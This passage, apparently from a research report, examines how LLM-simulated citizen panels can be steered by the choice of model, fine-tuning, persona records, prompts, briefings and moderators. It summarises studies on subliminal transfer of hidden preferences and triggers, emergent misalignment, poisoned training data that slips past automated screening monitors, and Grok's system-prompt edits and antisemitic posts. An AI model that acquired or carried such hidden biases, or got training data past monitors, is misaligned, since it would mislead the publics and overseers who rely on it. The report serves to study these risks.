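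On six of the seven questions tested, rooms simulated by GPT-6 Sol ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. This sometimes happened with other models too. In one test, GPT-6 Luna simulated rooms of six people who all wanted the government to improve the school curriculum before expanding childcare. After three rounds, all six wanted childcare first. Rooms with different starting majorities stayed further apart in some cases, mainly on the question of which climate technology to support.

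To find out how much the agents were persuading each other, Jang and colleagues reran the same rooms as "sealed monologues", in which each agent still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier speeches. The table shows the percentage supporting the position named in the first column, for GPT-6 Sol on four of the questions. The rooms in the last two columns all began evenly split.

| Position | Korean public | Model with no persona | All personas, before discussion | Rooms after debate | Rooms after monologues |
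|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to climate change before expanding renewables | 70 | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Support renewable technology before recycling | 51 | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| Stronger environmental penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Looser income limits on housing loans before special provisions for families | 53 | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

The debates and the monologues ended in nearly the same place. In five of the six models, all but Qwen, the average difference over all questions was clearly less than half an agent per room. In the ring example, too, the average is the same whether or not the agents hear each other.

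These discussions, however, ended on the side that most of the personas had chosen in the survey. With no persona, GPT-6 Sol almost never put adaptation before renewables, but the simulated groups almost always did. If an anchor explains this, it is the answer the model tends to give when it plays a Korean citizen, which is much the same for most of the citizens it plays. An inspector who asked the model for its own view would have predicted the wrong result on both climate questions. The real public's view would not have predicted the results any better, because Koreans were much more divided than the personas.

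Hearing other agents did have some effect. For GPT-6 Sol, a room's final count differed between debate and monologue by 0.32 agents more than between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the question about environmental penalties, the only one on which the personas were seriously divided.

The agents' own speeches had a larger effect. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol's agents to vote again without speaking, 16 percent of the answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. The rooms moved away from an even split when the agents had to write speeches and then read them back. If an agent concedes a point to the other side in a speech, that speech becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the agent's next speech and vote.

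The researchers prevented most changes of side by adding one sentence, in the first round only, that told each agent which side it supported. The share of GPT-6 Sol's agents that changed sides over three rounds fell from about half to almost none. In the other models, it fell from between 40 and 50 percent to between 1 and 27 percent. In a separate run, agents opened by arguing for an assigned side. None of them switched when they could see their own speeches, but 47 percent did when the researchers hid those speeches from them before the vote. Hiding an ally's speeches made no difference.

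This is some evidence against the hidden-anchor rule, which treats β as a fixed property of the agent, because a single line of the prompt could nearly cancel it in these models. The line might not work everywhere, since Probine and colleagues' agents drifted despite constant reminders. By adding or leaving out that line, an operator can also decide whether an evenly split panel stays split or becomes almost unanimous, and either choice sounds reasonable.

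A good transcript would not show whether participants had changed sides. Jang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the speeches on how well they justified their claims, whether they appealed to the common good, how respectful they were and whether they responded to others. On every measure except appeals to the common good, rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as well as rooms where almost half the participants did. The monologues also scored at least as well as the debates on the measures that applied to both.

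### The Korean reactor poll

The same researchers then tried to reproduce a real deliberation. In 2017, South Korea's president stopped work on two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume it. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, the 471 members spent 33 days on the question. They had a 70-page sourcebook, eleven video lectures and access to experts from both sides, and finished with a three-day forum. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that 59.5 percent voted to resume construction. The government then resumed it.

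Jang and colleagues based 498 agents on real respondents to the poll's first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion about the reactors. The agents voted, read short summaries of the two sides' arguments, voted again and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side.

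| | First answer | After reading | After debate | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

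The first answers depended heavily on the choice of model. Given the same personal details, Qwen produced a panel overwhelmingly in favour of the reactors and DeepSeek produced one strongly against them. The reading and debate brought the models closer together, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction. In the real panel, support for resuming construction stayed at 59 percent during the forum. A government that checked one model's result against the other five would have found the same majority each time, and would have been misled about what its citizens concluded.

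When asked directly, all six models correctly said that the real panel had recommended resuming. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with an invented name for the plant to check whether knowledge of the outcome was affecting the agents. With the invented name, no model's final result came more than two points closer to the real panel's, and GPT-6 Luna's post-debate support for resuming fell from 45 to 19 percent.

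Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the final results closer, to between 43 and 54 percent. But this mostly shows that the agents kept to the answers they were given. Depending on the model, 88 to 100 percent of the agents whose own opinion differed from the real person's first answer ended on the side they had been given.

The underlying model probably does not explain the whole gap. Each persona record contained only five facts about a person, and Park and colleagues' work suggests that a two-hour interview would have represented people's starting views much better. The two summaries, each about 340 Korean characters long, also replaced a month of study. Reading them reduced support for resuming in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points, whereas the real panel's support rose slightly after its lectures and sourcebook. A model with its reasoning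 switched on might also handle the arguments differently. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a simulation this limited, but weaker evidence about what a simulated panel with rich records and proper briefing would do.

### How much the other participants matter

If simulated citizens changed their minds mainly because of reasons that others gave them, the case that the underlying model dominates the outcome would be much weaker. Debates would then lead to different conclusions from monologues, and a group that heard better arguments for one side would move towards it. If the reasons came from the persona records, different models should also reach similar conclusions from the same records.

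In one of their reactor experiments, Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position and changed only the label saying where the argument came from. With no label, 75 percent of GPT-6 Sol's agents switched sides. That fell to 34 percent when the label named an expert and 18 percent when it named another participant, but rose to 93 percent when the label presented the argument as the agent's own previous speech. So arguments can move these agents a great deal, but all six models gave an argument less weight when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label, which is odd in a simulation of people deliberating together.

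The best opposing evidence comes from Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. They created five agents who strongly supported subsidies for electric cars and five who strongly opposed them, and surveyed them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its original side in all five models tested this way. With discussion, only 60 percent of Claude Opus 5's agents stayed on their original side, compared with 90 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and all of GPT-4.1's and Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

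The two studies made different comparisons, so this result does not necessarily contradict Jang and colleagues' result. In the version without discussion, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' agents wrote no statements and only answered the survey again. Jang and colleagues' agents also moved relatively little when merely asked again, and much more when they wrote speeches that nobody else would read. Either the other participants or the agents' own writing could therefore have moved Claude Opus 5's committed supporters and opponents. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not isolate the effect of hearing other people.

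The strength of the personas' views also matters. When the same researchers used personas with milder views, Claude Opus 5's agents came together just as closely without discussion. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1's agents moved further apart, and discussion then reduced the gap. With the same personas and procedure, the choice of model can determine whether a panel reports consensus or a lasting split, even if peers do most of the persuading.

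A pull towards the default position does not easily explain all the results from simulated political debates either. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* that simulated Republicans drifted towards the views of an agent with no assigned party, much as Taubenfeld and colleagues had found in 2024. But on some topics, agents from the same party became more extreme when they debated each other.

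In a small jury experiment, two models behaved differently when given the same cast. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man of murder. The simulated jury failed to agree in 17 of the 18 runs. GPT-4o's jurors changed their votes only about once per run, even when instructed to keep an open mind. Llama-4-Scout's jurors changed theirs twice per run on average, and six times with that instruction.

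Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier post-training, but the experiment cannot establish this. It has only three runs for each combination of model and instructions, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4o's training, and another language model chose who spoke next, which might have affected the votes. Most of the jurors' prompts also stated their initial votes. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could keep many jurors from changing their votes, though GPT-4o's jurors were just as stubborn when their prompts did not include an initial vote.

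None of these experiments fully separates the influence of peers' reasons from the influence of the model, because the same model writes the peers' speeches. If a simulated nurse persuades the simulated welder with an argument the model would have produced for anyone, the model has still influenced the welder indirectly. A better test would use a detail found only in the nurse's interview, such as an experience on a particular ward. Researchers could remove it from some runs to see whether the welder's vote changes, then repeat the comparison with other underlying models. If the experience shifted votes by a similar amount each time, the discussion would be passing on something from a real person.

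Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use of simulated debates for now: bringing out arguments for people to consider. Their GPT-6 Sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. The researchers could not check whether real Koreans would raise the same arguments. Steering would do less damage here than in a vote because readers can judge an argument on its merits even if a model wrote it, though they cannot judge arguments the model never produces.

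## Changing the conclusions by fine-tuning the model

When panels run on two different models reach different conclusions, the cause is hard to identify because the models differ in many ways. A cleaner test is to fine-tune one model to change only its views, then repeat the discussion with the same personas.

### Retraining the model behind a debate

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind so far in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The debates covered the four topics that most divided the parties in a 2023 Pew survey: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each debate had a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". Before the debate and after every round, each agent privately rated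 how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different personas.

The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards its position. It leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, and on those Democratic-leaning topics the Republicans shifted a lot. The partisans still drifted the same way when the researchers ran debates without the default agent, so they weren't simply deferring to a third speaker. Republicans who debated only other Republicans also became more moderate, but in an experiment with real people in England, groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised.

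Those debates used GPT-3.5, but the researchers switched to Mistral 7B, a small open model, for the fine-tuning. They asked an agent with a partisan background 100 neutrally worded questions about politics and collected 20 answers to each. Fine-tuning the model on these 2,000 answers took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. They then reran the debates without changing the personas. After fine-tuning towards the Republican side, all three debaters rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning towards the Democratic side had the opposite effect.

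The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A number called the rank determines the add-on's size. The table shows the default agent's rating of racism in the last round and each model version's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Seriousness of racism (0–10) | MMLU (%) |
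|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0 |
| Rank 16 | 5.1 | 57.6 |
| Rank 64 | 4.3 | 56.3 |
| Rank 128 | 2.5 | 54.3 |
| Rank 256 | 1.9 | 48.6 |
| Rank 8, plus preference training | 0.4 | 57.0 |

Preference training means showing the model a Republican and a Democratic answer and training it to favour the Republican one. It moved the rating furthest and lowered the model's MMLU score by only two points.

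A government that checked its supplier's model with MMLU would probably miss this. MMLU questions have right answers, and fine-tuning can change a model's answers about how serious racism is without making it less accurate on law or chemistry. A score of 57.0 also looks respectable for a model of that size, since Llama 2 7B, a well-known rival, scored 45.3. The rank-256 version's ten-point drop might have raised suspicion, so a capability test is more likely to catch steering when it is done clumsily.

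The ratings in the table are the default agent's, so they measure how far the model's own position moved, not how far the partisans did. The partisans should move less, according to the weighted average used earlier. They still moved, even though their life stories already covered the four topics.

Nobody appears to have repeated this fine-tuning experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect on a current model is unknown. It could well be smaller, since the two most capable of the six models that Brockers and colleagues compared changed their opinions least during discussion.

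Brockers and colleagues also came closest to a replication, with Mixtral, another older model. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change by five levels of agreement that the problem matters, picked 725 for each level from about 30,000, and trained a separate version of the model on each set. The level of agreement an agent gravitated towards rose steadily with the level in its training messages. Agents trained on the most dismissive messages gravitated to the dismissive side, which no other model's agents did even when their prompts told them to disagree strongly. The prompts also assigned matching opinions, so training wasn't the only influence, but the pattern was much weaker in the original Mixtral. The test covered one topic and two agents at a time.

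Fine-tuning can also steer a discussion through the model that chairs it. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed Flanders' 2019 election. They trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on each party's manifesto, because they considered ordinary assistants too agreeable to hold a party line. A simulated broker drafted the agreement. In initial tests, a broker without party training favoured the moderate parties, even though its prompt stated how much bargaining power each party had. The researchers therefore used the version trained on the manifesto of the largest party, N-VA, and instructed it to act as a neutral broker. N-VA was then the most influential party in all three simulations. This may be realistic, but the design cannot separate the effect of N-VA's bargaining power from the effect of having N-VA's own model write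 the agreement.

### Why a ban on fine-tuning would be costly

An operator could promise never to fine-tune, but its imitations of people would probably be worse, as Park and colleagues' results with a smaller model suggest. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. After training, its predictions came 26 percent closer to the distribution of human answers in studies that were not in the training data, and 71 percent closer when the training data included some conditions of an experiment and the model had to predict the others. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites similar work by Suh and colleagues, who fine-tuned on the answers of population groups and cut the gap between predicted and human answers by up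 to 46 percent.

The 71 percent figure is encouraging for a plan like Leike's, to train a model on a few real sessions and simulate the rest. But whoever selects the recordings can steer the simulation. Suppose the real sessions produce 1,000 speeches, half for spending more on distant generations and half against. If the operator drops 200 of the opposing speeches as unclear or repetitive, 62.5 percent of the remaining speeches favour spending more, yet the operator could still truthfully say that it trained the model only on citizens' own words.

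Banning operators from fine-tuning would also leave the developer free to make much the same changes in post-training. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead recommend regular checks and disclosure, in which developers explain the nature and purpose of any fine-tuning. For a panel, that explanation would have to cover the recordings the operator left out.

### How one change reaches every persona

Training can affect personas even when their descriptions stay the same. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that a model's default character influences all the other characters it plays. The researchers taught two small models four habits, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with a user's wrong answers, under 15 different opening instructions, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Habits learned under an instruction close to the default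 character, such as one describing a helpful assistant, tended to spread to other roles, while those learned in a more unusual role tended to stay there. The correlation between a role's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit stayed within it was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

In another experiment, they trained a model, without giving it any role, to comply with harmful requests. After the training, it complied with 26 percent of them even when explicitly instructed to refuse, up from none before.

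If opinions spread in the same way as these habits, that would help explain how a developer can shift a whole panel at once. Training the model on the welder's speeches, under the welder's persona record, would mostly change the welder. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues tested habits and short role descriptions rather than political views and long interviews. They also found that they could limit the spread by penalising the model during training for changing how it answers in a reference character. An honest operator could use this penalty to protect the other 99 citizens from side effects.

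### Views that the training data never mentions

The 2,000 answers in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment were openly political, and anyone could have read them. *Subliminal learning* is harder to spot. Cloud and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, found that a model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when that output has nothing to do with the preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

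1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the answers that remain.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, although no cats appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues tried other animals on a Qwen model. With Qwen's standard opening instruction, the strongest effect was for wolves, where the share of answers mentioning them rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent.

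Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. Learning to reproduce the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights roughly toward the teacher's, and part of that change produces the liking for cats. If so, transfer should be weak between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using versions of Pythia, a very small open model. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference.

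| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

So the teacher and student models need not be related, but it helps a great deal if they are. One run with unrelated models did produce a gain of 61 points. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated families, OLMo and Qwen. After a Qwen student was trained by an OLMo teacher that favored dogs, the share of its answers naming dogs fell from 10.1 percent to 5.2 percent.

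The risk to a panel arises when an operator runs short of recordings, has the underlying model write extra speeches, and then trains the same model on them. If a hidden instruction or earlier training had biased the model when it wrote the speeches, removing every sentence about the panel's question might not remove the bias from the data.

How much protection a persona record offers is unclear. Nief and colleagues found that the learned preference mostly disappeared when the opening instruction differed from the one used in training. In the wolf experiment, removing the instruction lowered the share from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. A welder's two-hour interview differs greatly from a standard opening instruction, so it might also weaken the preference, unless the operator trains the model with the interviews already in the prompt. Nief and colleagues also reported that the effect vanished when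 they trained all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on, but Tang and colleagues observed it under full training too. All of these experiments tested models answering as themselves, and nobody appears to have tested subliminal learning on simulated people.

Checking a student for its teacher's known preference may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire related preferences, which sometimes grow more than the teacher's own. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that more complex traits, including hidden behaviours that appear only under a particular condition, can also pass through unrelated data.

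### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change much more than the skill it was meant to teach. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, under a range of other training conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad effect disappeared in a control where Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned from the intention that the examples implied rather than from the code itself.

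A model could in principle learn only the bad habit. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that this narrow solution exists, but that a broadly misaligned one fits the training data better and is more stable, which helps explain why ordinary training produces it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces broad misalignment to a small set of internal directions that represent characters the model can already play. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero.

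*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) is the study most closely related to simulated people. The researchers fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then played 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. The researchers also gave GPT-4o's personas a personality questionnaire. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

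| | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the model's own answers (0–100) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Personas' moral answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personas' personality answers at either end of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |

The simulated people became much more extreme, even though their persona descriptions had not changed and the training data was all computer code. The harmless training also had a large effect on their moral answers, though not on their personality answers, so an operator who fine-tunes for an innocent reason still needs to check the personas afterwards. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions.

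More extreme answers do not necessarily change which side wins. Suppose 60 citizens give a proposal 3 out of 5 and 40 give it 2. If training pushes them to the ends of the scale, 60 will give it 5 and 40 will give it 0. The majority is the same size and the mean rises only from 2.6 to 3.0, but the gap between the two sides grows from one point to five. GPT-4o's answers also became less stable after the insecure-code training. When the same persona answered the same question several times, its highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases. This never happened before training.

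Costa and Vicente did not let the personas talk to each other, and a one-line description gives a model far less information than a long interview. We do not yet know whether detailed records would keep fine-tuning from changing the personas' answers.

Leike's plan to train on recordings of real people may carry less of this risk than training on text written by a model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but the same content did when presented as synthetic instructions and responses. An operator who had a model rewrite rambling speeches as neat questions and answers might therefore introduce a problem that the recordings did not have, although nobody has tested this with deliberations.

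### What screening the data can miss

Harmful training data can pass automated screens like those AI developers use to check data before training. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, using a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two automated classifiers on several sets of false factual claims, some of which made a model misaligned. Neither classifier flagged more than 2.25 percent of any set, and their scores did not distinguish the sets that caused misalignment from those that did not. They flagged 76 and 96 percent of a set of bad medical advice, so they worked well on openly harmful text. Recordings of real deliberations would also contain false claims, and an operator who deleted every false claim would end up with unrealistically well-informed simulated citizens.

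Inspecting each batch of data separately can also miss hidden effects. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in small models that data with little effect on its own can have such an effect once it is part of a larger mixture.

These studies concern data that makes an assistant misbehave. Data that shifts a panel's view of public spending would be even harder to screen out, because a well-argued speech for higher spending is harmless by any ordinary standard. So are most of the political opinions on which Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral. An inspector could approve each of the 2,000 training answers and notice the slant only by looking at the whole collection or by comparing the model's answers before and after training.

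## Persona records, briefing materials and procedure

An operator who never retrains the model still decides whom to imitate, what to tell the model about them, how to run the discussion and which result to publish. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, so the operator can easily use them to steer the outcome, and it is hard to prove that this has happened.

### Choosing and describing the citizens

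In the panel described earlier, suppose the operator replaces ten of the 60 citizens who named 1 percent of national income with ten people who would name 20 percent. Even if the model imitates everyone perfectly, the median rises from 1 percent to 3 percent and the mean from 4.85 percent to 6.75 percent. The transcript shows who took part, but not whom the operator interviewed and left out.

The new members may also influence the others. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) simulated agents with fixed views alongside neutral agents that could gradually adjust theirs. The more contact the neutral agents had with the biased ones, the more their opinions shifted. Ten activists who never change their views might therefore draw some undecided citizens toward their position.

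The next choice is what to put in each record. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model writes part of it in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They started with profiles from census data, with little more than age, sex, race and state. Models then added facts such as income and occupation, then subjective details such as political affiliation, and in the richest version wrote a free-form description. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the census-based profiles alone came closest to the actual 2024 presidential election result. The simulated voters moved further left as the model wrote more of their records, until the Democratic candidate won every state.

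The same drift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, and when one model played personas that another had written. A check that replaces only the underlying model could therefore miss the drift. Using records of real interviews avoids the problem, unless the operator has a model fill in what the interviews left out.

An operator may also have a model condense each interview to save space. Li and colleagues found that personas became more positive in tone as models wrote more of each persona. They did not test interview summaries, but a model's summary might soften the welder's complaints in the same way.

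The layout of the prompt and the format of the answer can both affect what a simulated citizen says. In *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of American presidential elections, an elderly woman's preference switched from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump when the researchers only moved Trump's entry within the prompt. She was a swing voter, and voters with firmer preferences would presumably be less sensitive to this. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that models were easier to steer with a persona if they answered in their own words before choosing an option. An operator who asks each citizen only for a number may therefore be giving the model's default position more weight. None of these choices would be visible in an ordinary transcript.

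### Standing instructions

The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to give each agent one of five levels of open-mindedness. They then showed the agents arguments against their beliefs on 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance seller had acted in bad faith. In all three models tested, agents assigned higher levels of open-mindedness changed their minds more often.

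The size of the effect depended on the model. In another test, the researchers set every agent to the highest level and had four of them argue against one. The outnumbered agent changed its belief in 47 percent of debates with Microsoft's Phi-4, 8 percent with Llama 3.3 and less than 1 percent with GPT-4o-mini. "Keep an open mind" is a reasonable instruction for any deliberator, and even if an operator published it, readers could not tell how much it had changed the vote. The opposite kind of instruction can have just as strong an effect. In Jang and colleagues' debates, one sentence restating each agent's side prevented most changes of side.

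### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a well-documented case of an owner using instructions to change the views a deployed model expresses. It also answers users on the social network X. Because Grok responds as itself, the case is evidence about chatbots, not simulated people.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt in violation of its policies, and it then began publishing Grok's prompts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

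The changes in July were official. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The Decoder printed another line, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it had good evidence for them.

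The *New York Times* asked Grok the same questions before and after the changes. According to The Decoder's summary, Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The newspaper took this as a sign of how far system prompts can control a model.

Grok also posted antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler that month. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a code update on 7 July had unexpectedly added outdated instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted by The Post Millennial.

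A week later, xAI explained another problem, this time with the newly released Grok 4. When users asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for statements by xAI or Musk to match the company's view. Willison (2025) found the correction in xAI's published prompts, where a new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

So an owner can shift a model's stated views within days by editing a few sentences. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could find the deliberate edits. But the outdated instructions arrived through other code, so an operator who publishes a system prompt may not have published everything the model reads. The Grok case doesn't show how far such edits would move a simulated citizen whose prompt includes a long interview.

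### Briefings that change who is speaking

A briefing can steer a panel through the facts it includes. In the reactor poll, the two short summaries moved one model's panel by 28 points. If the operator publishes the briefing, readers can check it for slant. New information can also change which kind of person the model is imitating, as Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Illusion of Intervention*, and readers would find this much harder to detect.

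The model fills the gaps in a persona record partly from everything else in its prompt, including text added later. In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. A real man's exercise history would be the same whichever coach he met. The model's character can change with the coach because the model has learned from text in which different kinds of people end up in different situations, so the situation is a clue to the person.

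The average answer that a model gives after a briefing can be written as:

*average answer = sum over kinds of person of (share of that kind, given the briefing) × (that kind's answer, given the briefing)*

In a randomised experiment with real people, the mix of people is the same with and without the briefing, apart from chance, so any difference comes from changes in their answers. In a simulation, the mix can change too. Suppose the welder's record could describe either a thrifty man who would name 2 percent or a generous one who would name 10. Without a briefing, the model plays the thrifty man in 75 percent of runs, and the average is 4 percent. After a briefing full of stories about grandchildren, it plays each man half the time, and the average is 6 percent. The panel's report would present the two-point increase as the result of persuasion, although neither version of the welder had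 changed his mind.

To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked what they call *negative controls*, questions about things that the new information should not affect, such as the person's race. Each simulated person started with an age and a sex. In one experiment, the person read a leading statement before a political survey question. In others, the person discussed a book or film with an assistant that was biased for or against it. The researchers asked the control questions in separate branches of the conversation so that they could not influence the main answer.

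They measured the difference between conditions by halving the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. If a persona says it is Republican, Democratic or independent in 50, 30 and 20 percent of runs under one statement, and 40, 45 and 15 percent under the other, the distance is half of 10 + 15 + 5, or 15 percentage points. Sampling noise alone produces some distance, but the researchers found substantial differences in most models, although two of the smaller ones showed very little when discussing films. Party is a less convincing control than race because a leading statement might actually change someone's party, at least a little.

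More detailed records did not always reduce the drift. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made it worse in several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely related to the topic, usually reduced it. The apparent effect of the leading statement also changed as the records grew, then settled down, which suggests that some of the original effect came from a change in the person being simulated. A two-hour interview specifies more about a person than an age and a sex do, but the welder's interview contains nothing about distant generations, so it lacks the kind of detail that reduced the drift. Nobody reading an ordinary transcript could tell whether the simulated person had been persuaded or replaced by a different one, because the operator would have to run the control questions separately to find out.

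### Turn order, moderators and stopping

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured how much influence an agent gains by speaking first. They had one strong model debate two copies of a weaker one on multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 80 percent of the time if the strong model spoke first and 59 percent if it spoke last. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last made up almost half of the difference.

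Those questions had right answers. Bandaru and colleagues instead studied political debates, trying all six speaking orders. They found that every agent's early statements leaned right when the Republican opened and left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing statements, so turn order in a debate about values may matter most when the operator ends it early. Readers can see the order in the transcript, but they would need further runs to learn whether it affected the vote.

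Operators can also steer a discussion through its moderator. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two agents with contrarian personas debate 100 topics from an online forum for five rounds. The moderator was either neutral or a "consensus builder" that looked for common ground. With the consensus builder, the agents' final positions were more alike and fewer debates ended in clear disagreement. The agents reported about the same confidence and mental effort under both moderators, so asking them whether they had felt pressure would not have revealed the moderator's effect.

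The debaters ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small model, and a larger one might be harder to influence. Reza measured agreement with software that scores how similar the final statements are in meaning, but it can rate two statements on the same topic as similar even when they disagree. The experiment therefore shows that a moderator can produce more agreement, but not that a moderator can choose what the agents agree on.

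A moderator who also makes the decision has much more power. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a hospital department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression. They kept the case reports and risk assessments identical and changed only the instructions to the chair and the deputy. An autocratic chair decided to operate immediately in 93 percent of runs, an avoidant one in 2 percent, and a chair with no assigned personality in 57 percent. The chairs differed mostly on when to operate, since at least 88 percent of decisions under each chair included surgery.

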